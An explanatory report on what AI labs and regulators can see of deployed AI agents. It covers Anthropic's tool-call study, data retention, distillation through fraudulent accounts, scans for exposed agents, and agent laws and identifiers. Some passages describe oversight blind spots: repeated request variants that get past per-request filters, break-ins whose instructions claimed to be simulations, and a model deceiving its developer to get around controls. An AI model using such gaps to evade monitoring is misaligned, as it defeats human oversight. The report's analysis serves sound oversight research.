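Suppose the furniture retailer's analyst builds her delivery agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic supplies both the harness and the model, so it can follow the work from her first instruction to the end of the session. It can also count sessions and users, and one of its analyses covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people.

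If she writes her own script instead, it reaches the model through Anthropic's *API*, the interface for requests from other software. Each request contains the agent's instructions and usually the conversation so far. The model may answer with a *tool call*, such as a command to change a delivery date, which her script carries out on the retailer's computers. Anthropic sees the command and whatever result the script sends back, but it never sees the spreadsheet.

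She could also use the same model through a cloud company such as Amazon or Google, which may then hold the stored requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that, for the models it describes, data from Amazon's Bedrock service stays with Amazon and data from Google's platform stays with Google.

| How the agent reaches its model | What the developer can normally see | What it normally can't see |
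|---|---|---|
| The developer's own product | Whole sessions, including when the user approves or interrupts an action | What people do with the results |
| The developer's API | Single requests and the tool calls in the answers | Which requests belong together, and what the tools really did |
| Another company's cloud | Depends on the agreement with the cloud company | The same as for the API, and possibly the stored requests |
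| An open-weight model on someone else's computer | Nothing | Everything |

### A study of nearly a million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the most detailed public account of the first two levels. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls made through its API in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude read each call with its instructions and conversation history, then judged whether a person seemed to be involved, whether the agent had safeguards, and whether the action was reversible. It also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy.

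The results were mostly reassuring. A human appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. Only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can usually test a change before they release it. Humans appeared to be involved in 67% of calls on complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest ones.

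In Claude Code, Anthropic could also measure the length of each turn, which is how long the agent worked before it stopped. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes about three months earlier. New users let Claude act without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

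Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, although experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Anthropic could notice the pattern only because it had whole sessions. From a single API call, it could not tell whether the user was watching when the agent took an action that needed no approval.

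### Which way the averages may be wrong

With a sample this large, chance alone would move the 0.8% figure by only about 0.02 percentage points. Any serious error would come from what Anthropic couldn't see or what Claude misjudged.

The 73% is probably too high as a measure of direct human involvement. When Anthropic checked Claude's judgments by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no human was involved, but it sometimes detected a human who wasn't there. For example, an agent that moderates customers' messages has text from people in its conversation even if nobody is directing it. Let $h$ be the true share of calls with a human involved, and suppose Claude wrongly detects a human in a fraction $f$ of the calls that have none. Then

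$$0.73 = h + f(1 - h).$$

The true share would be 66% if $f$ were 20%, and 46% if $f$ were 50%. But the share of calls whose results a person eventually reviews could also be higher than 73%, because somebody at the retailer may check every changed delivery date the next morning without Anthropic knowing.

The 0.8% is a share of calls, and Anthropic has no reliable way to group API requests into sessions. Suppose every session contains 50 calls. If no session has more than one irreversible action, 40% of sessions contain one. If irreversible actions occur only in sessions that contain nothing else, 0.8% of sessions do. Anthropic's sample is consistent with both, so a company can't tell from the average how likely its agent is to do something irreversible in a day's work.

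Like OpenAI's 99.9% coverage figure, the 0.8% gives more weight to agents that make many calls. A coding agent may edit files hundreds of times, while a customer-service agent looks up an order and sends one email. Since people can usually reverse a file edit, the share of *agents* that take irreversible actions is probably well above 0.8%.

Risk scores for single calls can be too low for a similar reason. An agent might read a list of customers, save it in a new file and upload the file to an outside server. The first two steps are ordinary office work, and the third may look ordinary to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains. Claude could read the earlier conversation if the customer's software included it in the request, but it couldn't see steps that another agent took separately.

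Anthropic also can't tell real actions from simulated ones. It doesn't know whether the financial trades that Claude orders ever take place, and it believes that many of the apparent data thefts in the sample were security tests. If so, the riskiest groups of calls overstate the danger of real use. Automated tests also tend to run without a person, so removing them might raise the 73%. But a real action can also look like a test. In the break-ins that Anthropic discovered in July, Claude's instructions described a simulation, and a classifier that relied on those instructions would probably have labeled the attacks harmless.

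Anthropic's limited view of customers' wider systems could bias the figures either way. A tool called "send email" may only queue a draft for a manager to approve, so the action is reversible and has a safeguard that Anthropic can't see. A tool called "update order" may charge the buyer's card.

Finally, Anthropic groups similar calls and leaves out groups with too few calls or customers, which protects privacy. This needn't affect the averages, but the results won't include a task that only one company's agents perform. They could therefore omit a single company's badly designed agent even if it was the most dangerous one in the sample.

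Anthropic acknowledges most of these problems and warns that averages can hide the riskiest uses. The study is good evidence that most tool calls on Anthropic's API were routine at the time, but much weaker evidence about how many agents work without supervision. The models available now are also considerably more capable than those in the sample.

### Requests that a lab doesn't keep

Some business customers have a *zero data retention* agreement, under which the lab doesn't store their requests or the model's answers. The lab can still check each request automatically as it arrives, but can't compare it with earlier ones.

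Some attacks are visible only when many requests are compared. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. If each version has a 1% chance of getting through, 300 versions have a 95% chance that at least one does. Checking requests one at a time will, by definition, have missed the version that succeeds, but a stored record would show 300 nearly identical requests from one account. Attackers have also used customers' stolen accounts or access keys to attack those same customers. According to ai.rud.is's account of the August risk report, Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time.

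On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of conversations with its most capable models, the Mythos class, which includes the widely sold Fable models. The rule applied on every platform but changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored business data. Approved reviewers can see a conversation in limited circumstances, for example after an automated system flags it. A log they can't alter records each viewing.

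The rule would let automated systems connect requests that arrive within the same month, but it would not show what a customer's tools did or whether an action was real. Some problems also take longer than 30 days to surface. Anthropic found the January break-in by Claude in August, and a 30-day store would have deleted the transcript by then unless something had already flagged it. The rule also does not cover less capable models, although people misuse those too. The misuse cases in Anthropic's (2026) September threat report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

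Retention creates problems for customers. Banks, hospitals and law firms often have strict rules about who may see their data, and they may have to tell their own clients about every company that stores it. A month of their requests in one place would also be valuable to a thief. Anthropic changed its plan in September. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system, designed with more than 100 customers, that can keep the stored data in the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic's software looks for signs of serious misuse and sends any warnings to the customer, without an Anthropic employee having to review them. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention.

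This arrangement should work well if a thief has stolen the retailer's access key, because the retailer is the victim and wants to know. It works less well if the customer is misusing the model, since the warning goes to the people responsible. Anthropic says it needs to correlate activity across accounts, but doesn't explain in its announcement whether the software will compare different companies' traffic.

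OpenAI is testing another way to detect patterns without keeping data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a system that looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal. If it works, it could catch the 300 similar requests while exposing very little data. But the signal covers only what the system was already designed to detect. Anthropic could not have gone back to look for misuse during its eleven-month filter outage if it had only a signal and no transcripts.

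### Customers who are not who they claim to be

Even full records don't show a lab who is sending the requests. Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese AI labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy some of Claude's abilities. *Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is a common and legitimate technique, but Anthropic's terms forbid this use of it, and the company doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

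The three labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, over 13 million of them from MiniMax. Across all three labs, the average was about 670 exchanges per account, which is unremarkable for a business customer, so most of the accounts would have looked ordinary on their own. Anthropic connected them through shared payment methods, matching internet addresses, synchronized timing and tens of thousands of similar prompts. In some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms, which gave Anthropic a partly independent second source.

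Resellers made this harder. One network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Such networks also spread traffic across Anthropic's API and other companies' clouds, so a single company may not see the whole operation. Counting accounts can therefore overstate or understate the number of users, because one organization may control thousands of accounts and one account may serve many people.

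Anthropic had an interest in publicizing the attacks because it competes with these labs and supports limits on chip exports to China. But according to Just Security, three leading US developers disclosed such attacks in February, and OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

The 24,000 accounts are only the ones Anthropic found. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw nearly half of its traffic switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. That shows good detection in one case. A smaller operation with more varied prompts would leave much less evidence linking its accounts, and there is no published estimate of how many such accounts Anthropic misses.

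### Scanning the internet for self-hosted agents

OpenClaw is a free personal assistant that runs on the user's computer and can act through email, calendars and other services. It supplies the harness, and the user chooses a model. If the model belongs to a lab, the lab receives the requests but may not know they come from OpenClaw. If the model is open-weight and runs locally, no lab receives the requests.

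Outsiders can find some of these agents by scanning the internet for OpenClaw's control page. Censys, a company that runs such scans, published an early count in *OpenClaw in the Wild*. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* and Constantinescu's *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (2026) both report counts by the security company SecurityScorecard. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports from late March, and CyberDesserts searched Censys' data on March 31 for *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026).

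| Date in 2026 | Exposed OpenClaw instances | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 31 | 21,639 | Censys |
| By February 12 | over 40,000, at 28,663 internet addresses | Techzine |
| February 12 | over 135,000 | Constantinescu |
| Late March | about 500,000 | *ASTELD* |
| March 31 | 63,070 | CyberDesserts |

The last two figures are days apart and differ by a factor of eight, so at least one of them is a poor measure of how many agents were exposed. Some of the variation comes from what each search looked for. The January search matched pages titled with OpenClaw's two earlier names, Clawdbot and Moltbot, so it would have missed any copy whose title already used the new name. Other searches may count several instances at one address. CyberDesserts notes that two scanning methods can give results that differ by a factor of a thousand on the same day.

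The March 31 search also covered only four *ports*, the numbered channels through which a computer accepts connections, and almost all its results came from OpenClaw's default port. Censys' *Ollama Drama*, which scanned for a different program, found more than 25% of copies on other ports. If OpenClaw users changed their port as often, a search of every port would have raised the count from 63,070 to about 84,000.

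The scans have a more basic limitation, because OpenClaw normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. For remote access, its documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel, which keeps the control page off the public internet. The scans therefore mostly count agents whose owners ignored or didn't know that advice. Agents set up as recommended are safer from outside attackers but missing from the count, and nobody knows how many there are.

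This makes the fall from 135,000 to 63,070 hard to interpret. CyberDesserts attributes it largely to users who closed the port after security warnings, and notes that their agents may still be running with the same permissions. Other evidence fits that explanation. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) studied OpenClaw's code and its public registry of *skills* (add-on instructions for agents). Activity peaked in the spring and was falling by the end of the study in mid-2026, so people were still building for OpenClaw in large numbers around the time the exposure count had halved. The number of new skills is only a rough guide to how many agents are running, but it doesn't depend on anyone leaving a port open.

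### Servers that run open-weight models

Other scans look for the models themselves. Ollama is a program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware. Like OpenClaw, it accepts only local connections unless the user changes a setting. *Silent Brothers*, a study by the security group SentinelLABS with Censys, found exposed copies of Ollama on 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning.

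That total is much larger than the number running at any one time. 36% of the hosts appeared only once, while a core of about 23,000 produced most of the observations. Home internet addresses can change, so one computer may also be counted as several hosts. But the scan leaves out anyone who kept the default setting or uses a different program.

About 48% of the hosts, or roughly 84,000, advertised support for tool calls. This shows that their models could serve an agent, but not that anyone had built one.

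The researchers also could not always tell who was responsible. Depending on the method, they lacked the information to classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the hosts. A lab that finds misuse on its own service can close the account, but someone who finds a misused model on an unknown home computer may not know whom to contact.

### Whether the most capable models stay in view

These unseen agents might matter less if the most dangerous work requires models that only a few companies can serve. At present the best models are closed, so anyone using one has to send requests to a lab or its cloud partners. The exposed Ollama servers mostly ran small models, usually compressed and most often with 8 to 14 billion parameters. An agent built on one of these would be much less capable than one built on Claude Fable 5.2.

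But open-weight models reach a given level of ability fairly soon after closed ones do. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the two on hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. In simulated attacks on a company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older.

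| Comparison | How far open-weight models were behind |
|---|---|
| AISI, hacking tasks, most of 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI, hacking tasks, mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking tasks, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The figures from the research group Epoch AI appear in its *Open-weight models*. They come from different tests than AISI's figures, so the table doesn't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Private tests may also give a larger gap, because developers can't train on questions they haven't seen. *How far behind are open models?* put the gap at 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones.

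Even ten months is a short time for an overseer that relies on closed servers. Anthropic's sample of tool calls dates from around the time of Opus 4.5. By June, GLM-5.2 roughly matched that model in AISI's simulated attacks, and anyone with suitable hardware could run GLM-5.2 without Anthropic seeing any requests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could also do many of the ordinary coding and agent tasks that had earned Anthropic much of its revenue.

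The delay may not stay this short. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many people run them through a hosting company. That company could in principle monitor the requests, but the model's developer couldn't.

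Lower prices give people a reason to switch to open-weight models. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model was less capable. People who want to avoid monitoring have a further reason to switch, and AISI notes that they can often remove an open-weight model's safeguards easily. The agents that labs can see are therefore unlikely to resemble the rest. If Anthropic bans a customer for misuse and the customer moves to GLM-5.3, the share of harmful requests in Anthropic's traffic falls even though the misuse continues.

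## What regulators can know about deployed AI agents

An AI lab at least receives the requests that its customers' agents send, while a regulator normally receives none. Regulators rely on companies' reports of which systems they run, complaints from the public, and inspections that usually start from those reports. Outsiders have checked how well this works for New York City's law on hiring software and for the US government's lists of its own AI. These cases aren't mainly about agents, but they have existed long enough to show what self-reporting leaves out.

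### A hiring law that lets employers decide whether it applies

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by sex and race. The employer must also post a summary of the results online and tell candidates about the tool.

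*Null Compliance* (2024) describes how 155 students at Cornell University looked for these audits in October and November 2023. They searched the web as job seekers might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice to candidates, and 11 had done both. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit. Emails to the employers turned up two audits that the students had missed.

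The other 95% didn't necessarily break the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than anything else, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two shops use the same program to score applicants. One rejects everybody who scores below 60, and the other gives the score to a manager who treats it as one consideration among several. Only the first shop has to post an audit, but a job seeker can't tell the two apart. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies and doesn't have to tell the city its decision. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

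The researchers call this situation "null compliance". They could count the employers that had posted audits, but not those that should have. The city can't count them either, so it can't calculate what share of employers obey the law.

The audits that employers post may also look better than the ones they don't. Each audit reports *impact ratios*, which are the rate at which a tool favors each group divided by the rate for the group it favors most. In US employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination. Only 9 of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. An employer with a bad result has a reason not to post it, because a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more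 than the city's fines.

The New York State Comptroller later checked how well the city had enforced the law up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the results, published in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem in the audits that 32 companies had posted, while the state's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.

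The 17 violations were only possible ones, and some companies may have had more than one. If all were real, the department caught about 6% of the violations at the companies it examined. The audits were public, so it didn't need more access to find the rest. According to DLA Piper, the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The department also learned little from complaints. When the auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the department. Real complaints may have been lost at the same rate. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) notes that the department received very few complaints and never checked whether the hotline was passing them on. Better routing would probably help only a little, because job seekers can't complain about a tool they haven't been told about.

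The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised, where appropriate, to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. Demonstrations could help a good deal because, unlike a website, they can show how much weight an employer gives a score.

The city also has trouble listing the AI its own agencies use. The Comptroller first criticized this in 2023. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that three years later the city still had no complete inventory and relied on agencies to report their own tools. A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report listed a record number of tools. He didn't claim the list was complete, and the record could come from agencies using more tools or reporting them better.

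### The US government's lists of its own AI

The US government should be able to list its own AI more easily than a city can list private employers' tools, because it can give its agencies orders. Since 2022, Congress has required agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells them what to include.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined early inventories from 23 agencies. Twenty of them reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, and 15 of those 20 had incomplete or inaccurate entries. Two listed items that turned out not to be AI.

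That review mostly concerned the entries agencies had made. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also covers entries missing from the inventory of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, which listed 126 active uses in June 2025. From documents and interviews, the auditors learned of unlisted tools that gather online information to help build criminal cases. They had also found that the inventory omitted AI used by ID.me, a contractor that checks taxpayers' identities. The officials responsible for that contract said they hadn't known ID.me was using AI.

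The IRS's criminal investigators told the auditors that they planned to add seven more uses to the inventory. The June 2025 inventory therefore covered at most 126 of 133 uses, or 95%. The share could be much lower, because the IRS had not yet searched thousands of contract documents for AI.

Later entries also show how much the first inventory missed. In August 2022 the IRS reported 10 uses. GAO found 43 others that had begun before then but did not appear in the IRS's internal inventory until 2023 or later, so the first list had at most 10 of 53 uses. Not all 43 omissions were mistakes, because the rules on what to include changed and agencies may leave some research and sensitive uses out of public lists. Still, anyone who read the 2022 list as a full count would have underestimated the agency's AI uses by a factor of about five.

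Delays continued. The IRS began work in November 2022 on a tool to spot employees who might be security threats, but the tool did not reach the inventory until June 2025.

IRS policy already required staff to report all AI, but it didn't specifically mention contractors' AI or law enforcement. The officials responsible for the missing tools said they hadn't realized the process applied to them. Most of the New York employers who replied to the researchers had also said the rules didn't apply to them. The IRS had a team that could check entries, but it suspended its quality reviews in early 2025 after staff cuts.

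Some agencies went years without publishing an inventory of their AI uses. According to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*, the Small Business Administration issued none from 2021 through 2024. It published its first in March 2026, listing seven uses.

OMB's latest combined inventory, published in April 2026, lists about 3,600 uses for 2025. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the increase over 2024 at 69%, while Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts it at 105%. Both give the same 2025 total, but they use different 2024 totals, about 2,130 and 1,757 respectively, probably because agencies added entries after the 2024 list first came out.

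Even the lower growth figure partly reflects better reporting. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, more than a quarter of the total increase. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* quotes a NASA spokeswoman who attributed the jump to changes in reporting, especially of research projects, and said there had been no major change in how the agency used AI.

The combined inventory leaves out the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community, so it wouldn't include the 103,000 agents that Pentagon staff built in under five weeks. Even if it covered the Pentagon, those agents might take up only a few lines, because the inventory counts *use cases* (purposes for which an agency uses AI), and one use case could involve a single agent or ten thousand.

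Common office tools are even harder to see. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) has agencies report certain widely used commercial AI in consolidated form. An OMB official quoted by FedScoop said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. If those employees start building agents with these chatbots, the inventory may not change.

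Even when an agency lists an AI system, nobody outside the agency may be able to assess it. Agencies have to describe the safeguards on *high-impact* uses, where AI is the main basis for an important decision. Brookings found that some of the required information was missing for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation.

### What current laws let a regulator see

The newest state laws mostly apply to companies that train the largest models, not to people who build agents with them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ calculations. It places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

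These developers must publish a report when they release a new model. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a *critical safety incident* within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours.

The law defines such incidents narrowly. They include deaths or injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, and harm from a "catastrophic" risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The break-ins that Anthropic found in 2026 probably didn't qualify, since nobody was hurt and Claude's instructions had described a simulation.

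The deadline also starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company can take seven months to notice one and still report it on time. If it never notices, it has nothing to report. A low number of reports could therefore mean either that the models are safe or that developers are monitoring them poorly.

SB 53's rule on internal use is the closest the law comes to covering a lab's internal agents. It requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models. The state receives the developer's conclusions but not the logs behind them.

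New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The Paypers, a payments news site, reported in November 2026 that the state had opened registration for large developers, which will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The register should be fairly easy to keep complete, because few companies train models large enough to qualify and earn more than $500 million a year, and outsiders can usually work out which ones do. But regulators could have a complete list of developers and still know very little about how many agents run on their models.

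Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Unlike an incident report, an audit can happen before the company notices a problem. Whether auditors find unmonitored agents will depend on whether they look beyond the company's own records.

The European Union's AI Act applies to more kinds of companies. Developers of the largest general-purpose models must notify the European Commission about them and report serious incidents. The Act also lists *high-risk* purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Companies that supply AI for these purposes must register it in an EU database, build it to keep logs, and report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. Companies that use it must keep its logs for at least six months.

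Amendments in 2026 postponed most of the high-risk duties until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Even then, the duties wouldn't cover the furniture retailer's delivery agent, because changing delivery dates isn't a high-risk purpose. They would apply if the retailer used an agent to choose between job applicants.

The EU has a partial answer to null compliance. A supplier that decides a system for one of the listed purposes is exempt because it poses little risk must still register the system. Regulators can then see who has claimed the exemption and check some of the claims, but a supplier that has never heard of the Act would still leave no record. The Commission proposed dropping the registration duty when it drafted the amendments, but the Council and the Parliament kept it.

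The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

| Measure | Who must report or act | What triggers it | Agents that fall outside |
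|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | A new model, a critical safety incident, or a regular summary of internal risk | Most customers' agents, and any agent on a smaller model |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large developers | Registration, or a critical safety incident | Much the same |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Large developers | A yearly audit from 2028, among other duties | Much the same |
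| EU AI Act | Developers of the largest models; suppliers and some users of high-risk AI | A large new model, a high-risk system going on sale, or a serious incident | Agents for other purposes, and personal use |
| White House accord | Six companies that agreed to it | Dates set by the White House | Agents that anyone else runs |

None of these measures seems to require a count of deployed agents, and the officials behind them don't appear to have claimed that they provide one, so nothing here shows that these regulators are overconfident. Others would be wrong to assume that the state would know if agents were causing harm just because a law requires incident reports.

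### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Chan and colleagues analyzed three ways to give regulators and others more information about agents. They thought the drawbacks needed more study, so they didn't call for governments to adopt these measures immediately.

An *agent identifier* is a label on what an agent sends. When the retailer's agent orders parts from a supplier, the order could carry a code showing that an agent sent it, and perhaps which one. The code could link to an *agent card* that lists the agent's model, tools, user and *deployer*, the company that runs the agent or its model as a service. If a regulator heard that an agent was running a financial scam, it could use the code on one of the agent's payments to find the deployer and ask the deployer to shut the agent down.

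*Real-time monitoring* means checking an agent's actions as they happen. A deployer could pause an unusually large purchase until the user confirms it, much as banks hold suspicious payments. This doesn't require anyone to store the agent's activity, but it works only for problems that a monitor can recognize immediately. Some problems involve many agents. For example, fifty shops' agents that keep raising prices together may be colluding, even though it is ordinary for one shop's agent to raise a price. A monitor would need identifiers to tell which agents were involved.

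*Activity logs* record what an agent did so that it can be examined later. They are most useful for harm that builds up slowly, as when a hiring agent rejects good applicants from one group for years. Investigators may need an agent's logs long after it has stopped running, and they may have to combine the logs of several agents.

Companies that provide tools can also keep logs, which would fill one of the gaps in what labs see. For example, a lab may know that its model asked to send an email, but the email company knows whether the email went out.

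These measures work best when a deployer can see everything the agent sends and receives. People who download a model and run an agent themselves have no deployer, so Chan and colleagues suggest checks by cloud companies and by the services that agents use. Anyone running thousands of agents probably rents computers from a cloud company, which could notice the heavy use and ask for proof of monitoring. Banks, shops and other services could also refuse agents that lack a trusted identifier.

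A cloud company would never see a lone agent running on a home computer. A bank might, because the agent would need a bank to move money, but it would learn nothing about an agent that only writes abusive messages or searches for flaws in other people's software.

So far, governments and standards bodies have mostly turned these ideas into voluntary advice and technical standards. The May 2026 guidance from Australia and its partners, for example, advises organizations on their own agents. In January, Singapore published a voluntary framework that recommends tying an AI agent's identity to a responsible person or department. The US standards agency, NIST, started an AI agent standards initiative in February and asked for comments on how existing login and permission systems could work for agents.

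The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on Web Bot Auth, a method in which an automated visitor signs its requests with a cryptographic key so that a website can check who operates it. OpenAI's browsing agent already signs its requests this way. The signature is close to the identifier that Chan and colleagues described, but signing is optional.

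The nearest thing to a legal requirement to identify AI agents may be the EU rule that people must be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. That disclosure goes to the person in the conversation, and it doesn't give a regulator a list of agents or show which agent was involved.

### Privacy, power and unlabeled agents

An agent that reads someone's email, does their shopping and pays their bills would produce a detailed record of their life. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or companies could use such records for surveillance, and that agents may be easier to watch than people because their activity passes through a few central companies. One protection is to give regulators only totals and require a good reason before they can see an individual's records. From totals, a regulator could learn how many agents make payments without reading anyone's bank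 statement, but would need identifiable records to trace a particular scam.

Identifiers could also strengthen companies that are already powerful. If banks accept agents only from approved deployers, customers have to use those deployers' agents, even if the agents collect too much data or work badly in the customer's language. Monitoring by cloud companies has a similar problem, because there are so few large ones that they would be monitoring much of society.

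An independent body could reduce this problem by giving identifiers to people who run their own agents. Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that automatically issues free security certificates to websites. But an identifier issued automatically to anyone could show that the same agent has come back, but not that its owner is honest or that anyone is monitoring it. Another option is to require identifiers only for risky services, such as banks or laboratories that handle dangerous germs, which would leave most personal use unaffected.

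The hardest problem is an agent that carries no identifier. It can use a bank's website as a person would, and it may be able to forge or steal identity documents. A request without an identifier could therefore come from a person or an unlabeled agent, just as a missing bias audit could mean that an employer broke the law or that the law didn't apply.

A bank could estimate how many of its payment requests come from unlabeled agents by checking a random sample. Suppose it gets 10,000 payment requests a day, and 3,000 carry an agent identifier. It phones the customers behind 200 of the other 7,000 and learns that agents made 10 of those requests. That is 5%, which suggests about 350 unlabeled agent requests a day. Identifiers would then cover 3,000 of 3,350 agent requests, or about 90%. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 83% to 94%.

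This estimate depends on customers telling the truth. Most people who use an agent to pay bills have no reason to lie about it, but a thief using an agent on a stolen account does, so the estimate would miss many of the most harmful agents. For large payments, the bank could instead require a verified person to approve every request, whether or not it carries an identifier. That would protect the bank even from agents it can't detect, but customers would lose some of the convenience of using an agent.
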